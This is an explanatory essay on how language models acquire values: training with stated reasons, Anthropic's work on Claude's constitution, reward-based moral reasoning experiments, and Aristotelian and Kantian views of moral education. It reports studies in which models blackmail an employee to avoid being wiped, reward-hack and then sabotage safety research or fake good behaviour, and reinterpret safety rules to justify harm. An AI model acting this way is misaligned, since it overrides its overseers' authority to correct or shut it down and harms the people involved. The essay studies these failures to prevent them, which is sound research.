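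The researchers started with copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, that had so far learned only to continue text. They first trained each copy on one of two sets of computer-written documents about how the model was supposed to behave and why. In one set, the model's taste in cheese came from a belief that things should be affordable, and in the other it came from a fondness for American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, using the same chats in which the assistant said which cheeses it preferred.

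Afterwards, the first copy preferred the more affordable option in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but no training on cheese showed the same values more weakly, so the examples contributed to the effect. A reason narrows the rules that a learner has to consider, and in this experiment the researchers could control which rule the model learned by changing the reason.

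Because only the documents differed between the two copies, this is unusually clean evidence that reasons can change what a model learns. But a preference for cheap paintings is very different from moral conduct, and the method would presumably work for worse values too, since it worked for both affordability and pro-American values.

### Insecure code for a good cause

A stated reason can also change what a model learns from bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

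In another version, the assistant gave the same code, but the users said they wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on computer security. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) notes that models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. A likely explanation is that several kinds of assistant could write the same code. An assistant that hides a security hole in code for an unsuspecting customer is probably malicious in other ways, while one that gives the same code to a teacher who asked for it is only being helpful.

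The stated reason didn't prevent all the bad behaviour, though. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that models trained on the classroom version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. When a prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, they also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none with the same prompt, so the trained models weren't simply following an instruction. Perhaps they had learned to behave badly whenever a prompt mentioned a class.

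The problem seems to depend partly on where the training answers come from. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on answers of the kind they would have written themselves. When the questions had a classroom framing, models trained on insecure code without a stated reason gave misaligned answers 44.5% of the time, while models trained with the classroom reason gave none.

All these models learned by imitating written answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used reinforcement learning instead. Their model could cheat on programming tests by passing them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. When training rewarded the cheating, the model also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the researchers told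 the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct never appeared.

This result matters for verdict feedback because the experiments rewarded the same behaviour in both cases. If a father says "well done" when his daughter lies in a card game that allows bluffing, she learns how to play, but if he says it after she tells the same lie to a neighbour, she learns something much worse. However, the reason given in these experiments only makes an act innocent. It doesn't explain why anything is wrong, and developers mostly want to teach models not to do harmful things.

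### Blackmail by email

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a language model works as an agent, which means it can do things like read and send emails. In one test, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from company emails that a man called Kyle plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

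The models that did this often gave reasons. One wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail, but it gave this concern far too little weight. It called the matter "an ethical gray area" and went ahead, reasoning that it couldn't serve American interests if it was no longer running.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of Anthropic's work on the problem, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that in unfamiliar situations the Claude 4 models fell back on what they had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. Anthropic had done the models' safety training almost entirely with ordinary chats in which the model had no tools for acting. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

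The researchers then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
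| Near-copies, with good conduct and more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with more ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

About 10,000 example transcripts of good conduct cut misconduct by only about a third. This was surprisingly little, because the transcripts all closely resembled the tests and another language model had checked that the assistant behaved well in every one.

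To get transcripts with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its responses and deleted them before training. The best instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and speak up against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Claude then discussed ethics at greater length, and training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the difference doesn't come from the number of examples.

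Training a model on near-copies of a test can improve its behaviour on that test, but it brought no improvement in a broader automated check for misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Advice for a power company

In the advice transcripts, the user faces the dilemma. One user is responsible for the cybersecurity of a regional power grid. Its automatic defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network, but attacks have become too fast for humans to approve a response in time. He asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.

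The assistant declines to choose a number, because the decision needs knowledge it doesn't have and belongs to the people who run the grid. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. It also suggests allowing immediate action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and speeding up approval for the rest.

Nobody in this conversation threatens to wipe the assistant, and it has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved Claude's conduct in the tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the model trained on advice did better on the broader check. Giving advice is very different from deciding what to do about Kyle, so this is much stronger evidence of generalisation than the improvement from the near-copies.

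The model's written reasoning changed too. After the advice training, it considered five options in the Kyle scenario. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and rejected telling others about the affair because the affair had no legitimate connection to the technical decision. It concluded that the new leaders were entitled to change direction, even though that conflicted with its own goal. Its decision rested on a consideration that the earlier model had dismissed.

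### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". Their most informative test of this concerned how Claude had produced the advice. Claude first wrote and revised dilemmas based on parts of Anthropic's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should think and behave. It then drafted answers, having been instructed to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

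Skipping the step that revised the dilemmas gave 2% misconduct, within the margin of error of the full method. Skipping the final step, which rewrote the answers, gave 19%, almost as bad as with no extra training. So advice alone did very little, and nearly all the benefit came from rewriting the answers.

But besides giving better reasons, the rewritten answers may also have given wiser advice, shown more caution, or deferred more to whoever had authority. The near-copies have the same problem, because the best instructions for those told Claude to leave final decisions to humans. A model that has learned to do that won't blackmail Kyle, whatever other reasons it has picked up.

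The transcripts that worked poorly also contained some ethical reasoning. In one, an AI that helps repair fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". This AI says much less about its obligations than the AI in the transcripts that worked well. The researchers therefore compared a little ethical reasoning with a lot, and the instructions that produced the longer reasoning also changed other things.

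Another of their variants suggests that something besides reasons matters. They trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved very well, placed after an instruction to stop at nothing. Training on these responses reduced misconduct more with the instruction than without it. As with the insecure code, what the model learned from a response depended on what came before it.

A stricter experiment would keep the assistant's decisions and advice the same and change only the reasons. One model could be told that blackmail is wrong because it coerces people and violates their privacy, and another that it's wrong because it takes up too much space in the inbox. If both models behaved equally well afterwards, the content of the reasons would have made no difference.

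Even then, the model might have learned to write good reasons and to behave well as separate habits. "Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation in the assistant's response, and the researchers had switched off its separate thinking before it answers. To test whether the explanation guides the conduct, they could change a fact it relies on. If Kyle turned out to be an intruder with no authority to wipe anything, a model that had deferred to his authority should alert the company, though it still shouldn't blackmail him.

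This training also differs from the father's remark, "That was bad, because she was counting on the book." Claude learned from demonstrations with commentary, not from responses to its own actions, and such demonstrations provide much more information than approval does.

The researchers tried one kind of approval by selecting transcripts with the preference model, a program that scores answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback. This worked even worse than selecting transcripts for good conduct. They think this preference model was a poor judge of such situations, so the result may not count against approval in general. They report similar effects from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but they give no figures. They also don't believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

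Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is a real improvement, but Anthropic trained the models, wrote the constitution and designed the test. The later models' training had also improved in many other ways, so the perfect scores can't be credited to explanations alone.

### Reading before practice

A developer can also explain its values to a model before the model practises applying them, as in the cheese experiment. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the training documents nor the constitution covered the test scenarios.

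The stories let the researchers describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed an AI setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced how often misconduct occurred by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

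A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared models on their factual knowledge of the document, their answers to open questions about values, and their behaviour in the blackmail test. Models that did better on one tended to do better on the others. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. The models may be able to describe the values without having fully adopted them, as a child can explain what her family believes about lying without sharing the belief.

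Reinforcement learning didn't erase the effect of training a model on text about the constitution. The researchers applied the same reinforcement learning, aimed at harmlessness, to several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had already been trained on such text. Every version improved, and those that had behaved better at the start stayed ahead.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of reading documents about values on a problem much like Kyle's, using two models from outside Anthropic. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues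 then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations in which an assistant followed these principles.

Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the reading nor the fine-tuning alone reduced it nearly as much. However, the documents were about self-preservation, so they addressed the temptation in the test much more directly than Anthropic's constitution does.

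Li and colleagues also compared their method with deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason in writing about its developer's safety rules before it answers. Models trained this way, without first reading the documents, misbehaved 48% and 14% of the time. The comparison covers only the first stage, in which the model imitates examples of such reasoning, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows in the original method.

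With enough practice, the advantage of reading first can disappear. The researchers varied the number of practice conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, reading first gave about the same result as ten times as many conversations with written reasoning. This comparison leaves out the 41 million tokens of documents, which also had to be produced and trained on. With the largest numbers of conversations, both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so the test can't show which is better beyond that point. This suggests that reading the explanations first mainly reduces the amount of practice needed, at least when the practice includes written reasoning.

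### Explanations or more rules?

A developer who has written "keep your promises" could add "because people make plans that depend on them", or could add "including promises about books, telephone calls and birthday parties". The explanation might help with cases that nobody foresaw. The longer list leaves less to interpretation. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with three written specifications, each containing the same five rules:

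- one with just the rules and what they require
- one that also explains the values and motives behind each rule
- one that instead divides each rule into many subrules, and is as long as the version with explanations

Models trained on the rules with explanations and models trained on the rules with subrules both showed less misconduct than models given the same amount of training on the rules alone, so part of the benefit of explaining may come simply from giving more guidance.

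Explanations did work better against what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. A list of subrules can leave gaps to exploit, but an explanation states a rule's purpose, which makes it harder to argue, for example, that a rule meant to protect employees requires putting one in danger.

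This experiment concerns a disagreement between developers. Anthropic relies heavily on explanation in its constitution, hoping that Claude will develop good judgement, while OpenAI has put more weight on clear rules in its Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

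OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter, but it has not yet published results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. The detailed evidence that such training works comes from Anthropic and its research fellows.

The new Spec gives reasons for some of its guidance. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but should leave the choice to him. The Spec explains that a model which privately decides what people "really" want undermines their ability to run their own lives. That reason extends easily to other personal decisions, such as quitting a job, getting a tattoo or proposing marriage.

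In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still sees the Model Spec as a document of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He thinks the contrast has, if anything, grown, because OpenAI removed passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. He mainly criticizes the new examples. In many of them, several principles would support the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

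Refusing to help someone blackmail a colleague fits harm minimisation, human agency and care equally well, so a model could learn to refuse without learning which value should take priority when two conflict. It would learn more from a case where honesty and care conflict, such as a nervous best man who asks, ten minutes before the wedding, what it thinks of his terrible speech.

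## What happens when moral arguments themselves are rewarded?

Anthropic gave Claude examples of good ethical reasoning to learn from. In mathematics, developers can skip that step and reward a model for getting the answer right. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A program rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics, coding or logic, and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but not for the content of its reasoning.

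On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems the model solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, tried other approaches, and wrote "wait" before going back over a step. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of this kind in that training, so this result is the strongest evidence that verdicts alone can teach reasoning.

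For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the program scored each one against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the whole of each correct answer more likely, including the reasoning that led to it. But if all 16 answers are wrong, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

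### Does the reward create the reasoning?

This kind of reward can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) went further and argued that all the reasoning paths of a model trained this way already exist in the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. With hundreds of tries at each problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained one.

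Most of the newest evidence supports the same conclusion. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the starting models they were trained from, giving each model eight tries at each physics and mathematics problem. The trained models gained mostly by finishing within the length limit or by being right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong all eight times added at most 2.1 percentage points. But the starting models had already learned to reason at length, which may have left less for the reward to add.

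Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

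There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first learned two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), a combination that its earlier training had left out. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on an arithmetic puzzle went on to solve puzzles whose solutions had a structure they hadn't seen before. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified method solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models learned to solve a wider range of problems when a teacher gave guidance on those just beyond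 their ability, although such guidance gives a model more than a verdict on its answers.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes a middle view that seems about right: short training mostly draws out existing ability, and longer training can add some new ability. The theory in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) suggests why adding ability is hard. In the worst case, a learner rewarded only for outcomes may need exponentially many attempts to improve much on its base model, as with the learner guessing the twenty-digit code. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show the limit of what the largest models can learn.

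For moral reasoning, a reward might only need to draw out ability a model already has. Reliably bringing out the best of the moral arguments the model has read would be valuable, but it is hard to decide what to reward.

### No answer key

A program that checks a sum gives the same mark every time, but when no program can check the answer, developers usually use a preference model as the judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls such a judge an approximation, with flaws that the model in training can find. DeepSeek kept learned judges out of its reasoning tasks for this reason. It used them later for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on people's preferences could lead the model to exploit the judge. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* likewise contrasts subjective preferences with mathematics and code, where a correct answer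 earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

A correct answer in mathematics is also much better evidence of good reasoning than a correct moral verdict. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, whereas a random yes-or-no verdict on a moral question is right half the time. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, rewarding only the outcome can hide invalid steps. In ethics, it would reward many bad arguments. For example, "She should stop for the cyclist, because cyclists tend to be rich" would get full marks because the verdict is right.

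### Marking against a theory

One way to replace the missing answer key is to take the answers from a chosen ethical theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas on which people disagreed, choosing between two options each time. It considered each dilemma as a utilitarian (produce the most good), a deontologist (follow your duties) and a virtue ethicist (act as a good person would). In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian, but not when reasoning as a deontologist or virtue ethicist.

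For the reinforcement learning, An and Du kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. They trained on 119 of these and tested on 50 others, with a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each theory. The reward had two parts:

- 3 points for the option that the theory favoured, −1 for the other option, and −3 for no clear choice
- 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords that appeared in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2 points

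A wrong choice with plenty of keywords earns 1 point and a right choice with none earns 3, so keywords can't make up for a wrong choice. But the scores of two right choices can differ by as much as 2 points because of keywords alone, and a keyword earns the same in a nonsensical argument as in a good one.

The test question didn't mention any theory. The models scored as follows on the unseen dilemmas:

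| Theory rewarded | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The scores for the three theories always add up to 1, and the formula magnifies the differences between them, so a score isn't the percentage of choices that were correct. At one possible setting of the formula, a model whose choices agreed with utilitarianism 80% of the time and with each of the other theories 40% of the time would score 0.96 for utilitarianism.

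The utilitarian model was still improving when training ended. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then declined. Training towards virtue ethics never raised the score. An and Du think this is because the base model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Two of the models succeeded on new dilemmas, which shows that they learned more than a list of answers. Whether marking their reasoning helped is unclear, because An and Du had no comparison model rewarded only for its choices. The training also can't establish which moral theory is right, because the researchers decided that when they wrote the reward formula, as with the moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, killing the wounded soldier earns 3 points under one version of the formula and loses 1 point under another.

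### A model that marks its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tried rewarding a model for the quality of its arguments, hoping this would also improve its judgements.

The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels. A large language model picked out situations in which two duties clashed and translated them into logic. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. This check rules out dilemmas with an easy compromise, but the logic cannot express that one duty outweighs another. The promised book and the injured cyclist would appear only as two conflicting duties, and the judge would have to decide which mattered more.

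The model in training, Gemma-4 4B, argued each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It wrote eight arguments at a time and then judged them itself. Eight arguments make 28 pairs, and it compared each pair in both orders, which makes 56 comparisons. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the result counted as a tie. From these results, a program estimated a strength s for each argument, on the assumption that the chance of argument i beating argument j is

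e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> + ν e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>)

where ν is greater than 1, to leave room for ties. If ν is 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The reward was the argument's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others, and training favoured arguments whose reward beat the average of the other seven.

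The judge matched people's ratings reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it had a stable preference about two-thirds of the time, and that preference agreed with people's ratings in 78.5% of cases, rising to 93.3% where people's preference was strongest.

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside its training:

| What the model did | Before | After |
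|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show that the model had become more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, but the other rows show that it hadn't become a better judge. It might well tell the girl that she had done nothing wrong if she described the rainy Friday, and it might agree with her friend if the friend described it instead. If the girl asked how to make her friend less petty about a book, the model was a little more likely than before to answer as if the friend really was being petty. It also got slightly worse at the fables, the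 only test with a clear right answer.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to do so from the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has just said. The training didn't penalise false premises. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. When they gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples of how to answer, it changed its verdict after reordering only 2.1% of the time and sided with the narrator much less (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Four random examples were enough to lower the rate of changes after reordering to 4.3%, so this kind of consistency is weak evidence of good judgement.

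#### How "must" earned a reward

The model went through the training dilemmas twice. In an argument about the death penalty, it wrote on the first pass that a human being has unconditional worth *because* he is a rational agent. On the second pass, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality". Across the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer.

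The training unintentionally rewarded words of necessity such as "must". When the model compared its eight arguments on a dilemma, the ones with more of these words tended to win, and this tendency was stronger than for any other feature of style the researchers measured. Training then made such arguments more common in later rounds. Part of the rise came from the answers getting longer, but about a quarter of it remained after the researchers allowed for length.

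The model used the new style whichever theory it was defending. When it argued as a Kantian, it used less Kantian vocabulary than before, so it seems to have learned a style of arguing rather than a theory. It also used "can", "may" and "might" more often, so it hadn't simply become dogmatic. An argument can give reasons without the word "because", but a judge that favours "must" is rewarding firmness, and an argument can be firm without giving any reasons.

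The experiment used one small model, trained only once in each version, and no people graded its arguments. However, two variations on the training also made the model more consistent without improving its judgement. One used invented dilemmas instead of the novels, and the other also trained the private thinking that the model writes before its answer.

### Do the stated reasons drive the verdicts?

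A model that writes excellent moral arguments may not reach its verdicts through them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which language models gave fluent explanations that didn't match what had determined their answers. For their own study, they asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas and had another model sort the reasons by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with roughly 20% among people.

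The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They argue that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development behind it. The high scores alone don't establish that, because, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, Kohlberg's top stages describe much the same language that developers reward. The models also reasoned at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, but that doesn't establish it either, since a moral philosopher might appeal to principles in every one too.

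Their more interesting finding is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Across all models, reasons and choices matched fairly well (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their choices, and thought that people at most stages could defend either choice. So it's doubtful that a choice has a stage at all, and the mismatch is only a hint that the models' stated reasons don't determine their choices.

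Fine-tuning can change which reasons a model gives. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained three models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and trained other copies on reversed versions of those rules. They posed dilemmas in which, for example, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. After training on the reversed rules, LLaMA-3.2-11B gave self-interested reasons, such as avoiding damage to someone's reputation, in 85% of sampled answers. The figure was about 65% for Pixtral-12B, while Qwen-3.5-9B still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time. A prompt urging honesty and fairness made all of LLaMA's sampled reasons moral again.

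On a separate test, 63.4% of the answers from the LLaMA model with reversed rules were wrong, but the act in each followed from the rule the model stated. An auditor who checked only whether the model acted on its stated reasons would have passed these answers. Nor does this consistency show that the rule produced the act, since the training examples contained both rules and acts.

A more informative test is to interfere with the reasoning and see whether the verdicts change. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked six models to reason through moral questions in four steps. The models gave the expected answer 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any ethical theory, but 53.4% when they had to stick to one. So the reasons they were allowed to use affected their verdicts, unless the instruction to use one theory affected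 the verdicts directly.

In a further experiment with three models, Huang and colleagues found that the main moral theory changed from one reasoning step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. A model might begin with a duty, move on to consequences and finish with character. This could be confusion or a sensible response to a case where several things matter. An automated rater gave the changes low scores for justification, but people who judged a small sample accepted 94.4% as logical. Using that rater's scores as a reward would train models to avoid changes that people find reasonable.

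### Would a better judge fix it?

A defender of rewarding arguments could say that DeepMind's experiment shows only that a small model is a poor judge of itself. A better judge might detect when an argument assumes the user's story is true. Developers could compare its scores with people's and also base part of the reward on what the model does.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested a larger judge, Gemma-4 31B. It failed to reach a stable preference on only 10.7% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for the small judge, and it agreed with three argumentation experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But its stable preferences matched people's only slightly more often than the small judge's did (80.4% against 78.5%), and the researchers never used it as the judge in training. The small judge had also agreed with people fairly well, yet it still rewarded "must". A judge that marks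 people's arguments accurately may still do badly with arguments from a model that has had thousands of chances to learn what the judge rewards.

Human-written marking criteria would give the judge less freedom. For MoReBench, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria covering 1,000 dilemmas. A judge with such a list could reward an argument for noticing that the girl had made a promise, regardless of how firmly the argument was worded. None of these studies used the criteria as a reward, and Zhu and Lazar found many of the criteria too narrow. A model trained on them might also learn to mention as many considerations as possible, which would repeat the problem with the keyword reward.

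Singh (2026) found in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* that rewarding moral reasoning worked about as well as rewarding actions in the largest of three models, although nobody had checked the judge's scores against people's. Rewarding actions makes it harder for a model to earn points just by talking well, but somebody still has to decide which actions are right.

A program can check some features of a model's moral judgements, such as their consistency, without knowing the right verdict. For example, a developer could have both parties describe the same quarrel and reward the model only when its two verdicts are compatible. A model that told the girl and her friend that each of them was in the right would lose points. This would target a weakness that DeepMind's training barely affected, but it could fail in the same way as the reordering test, because a model that always sided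 with whoever had lent the book would pass every time, even when the borrower had stopped to help an injured cyclist.

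## Could approval teach more than what the teachers approve of?

Suppose the girl promises to lend a book to Marek, whose family has just arrived from abroad, and then doesn't bother. Her father, who thinks promises to foreigners don't count, says "Fine." He says the same the next three times it happens. If she learns perfectly from his verdicts, she will conclude that she may break her word to foreigners, and she will get full marks on any test that uses his verdicts as the answer key.

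The main philosophical objection to learning morality from approval is that approval shows what the teachers like, which may not be what is right. A moral reasoner has to be able to discover that her teachers are wrong. Having the teachers give reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a reason like "he's only a foreigner" would just teach her the same bad rule faster. Finding her a better teacher doesn't solve it either, because whoever chose the teacher would already need to know right from wrong.

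How serious this is depends on what a moral judgement is, and philosophers have never agreed about that.

### Learning to enjoy doing right

Aristotle thought that moral education had to begin without reasons. Myles Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains this through Aristotle's distinction between "the that", such as knowing that it is just to share, and "the because", which is understanding why. Aristotle expected the audience for his ethics lectures to have learned "the that" from a good upbringing, so that he could supply "the because".

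A good upbringing requires both telling a child what is just and guiding her in doing just things until she enjoys them for being just. Only then, on Burnyeat's reading, has she made the judgement her own. She can say "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings" and mean something that a child who has only been told so can't. She still needs practical wisdom to understand why just things are just ("the because"), and that understanding can correct mistakes in what she learned first.

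Shame may contribute to this as much as pleasure does. *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a book by Marta Jimenez, who argues that shame leads learners from wanting a good name to loving what is noble. She says they want decent people to see their acts as signs of good character, which is already more than wanting praise. Other scholars object that nobody can enjoy acting nobly before they love what is noble. Jimenez replies that learners have some of that love from the start, but the reviewer points out that Aristotle says nature gives us only the capacity for virtue.

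This is a believable account of how a child comes to care about justice, but it depends heavily on who brings her up. The review notes that shame is tied to the values of one's society, which may be bad. Jimenez thinks learners should care about the opinions of decent people, rather than everybody's or nobody's. But the girl has to work out who is decent, and her father is her main example. If he has taught her to be ashamed of being seen with Marek, she will arrive at Aristotle's lecture with the wrong "that", a mistaken belief about what is shameful, and hope to learn why it is true.

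### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. He thought only the first shopkeeper's act had moral worth, and Kantians object to teaching morality through reward for the same reason. A girl who keeps her promises because doing so has brought her smiles is like the second shopkeeper. More smiles might make her more reliable, but they wouldn't change her motive.

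Kant also held that the moral law must be "self-given" (Hills 2013, *Moral Testimony*). This gives Kantians a clear account of how the girl could conclude that her father is wrong. She can ask whether she would be willing for everybody to act on his principle. If she were, she would be agreeing that people in most of the world may break their promises to her, because she is a foreigner nearly everywhere.

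A Kantian still has to explain how she comes to ask. Children start out responding to smiles and scoldings, and if acting from a reason is different in kind from being disposed by reward, it is hard to see how years of such feedback could lead from one to the other. A Kantian can reply that how people acquire an ability doesn't settle what it is an ability to do. A boy may learn to add because his uncle gives him sweets for right answers, and later see that seven and five make twelve whether or not he gets any sweets. But it is less obvious what the girl can check her father's verdicts against, whereas the boy can check his uncle's sums by counting marbles.

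### Approval from a distance

Sentimentalists think a learner can check her moral judgements against more approval. They hold that a moral judgement is itself a kind of approval or disapproval, corrected for certain distortions, so they see nothing wrong with learning it from other people's approval.

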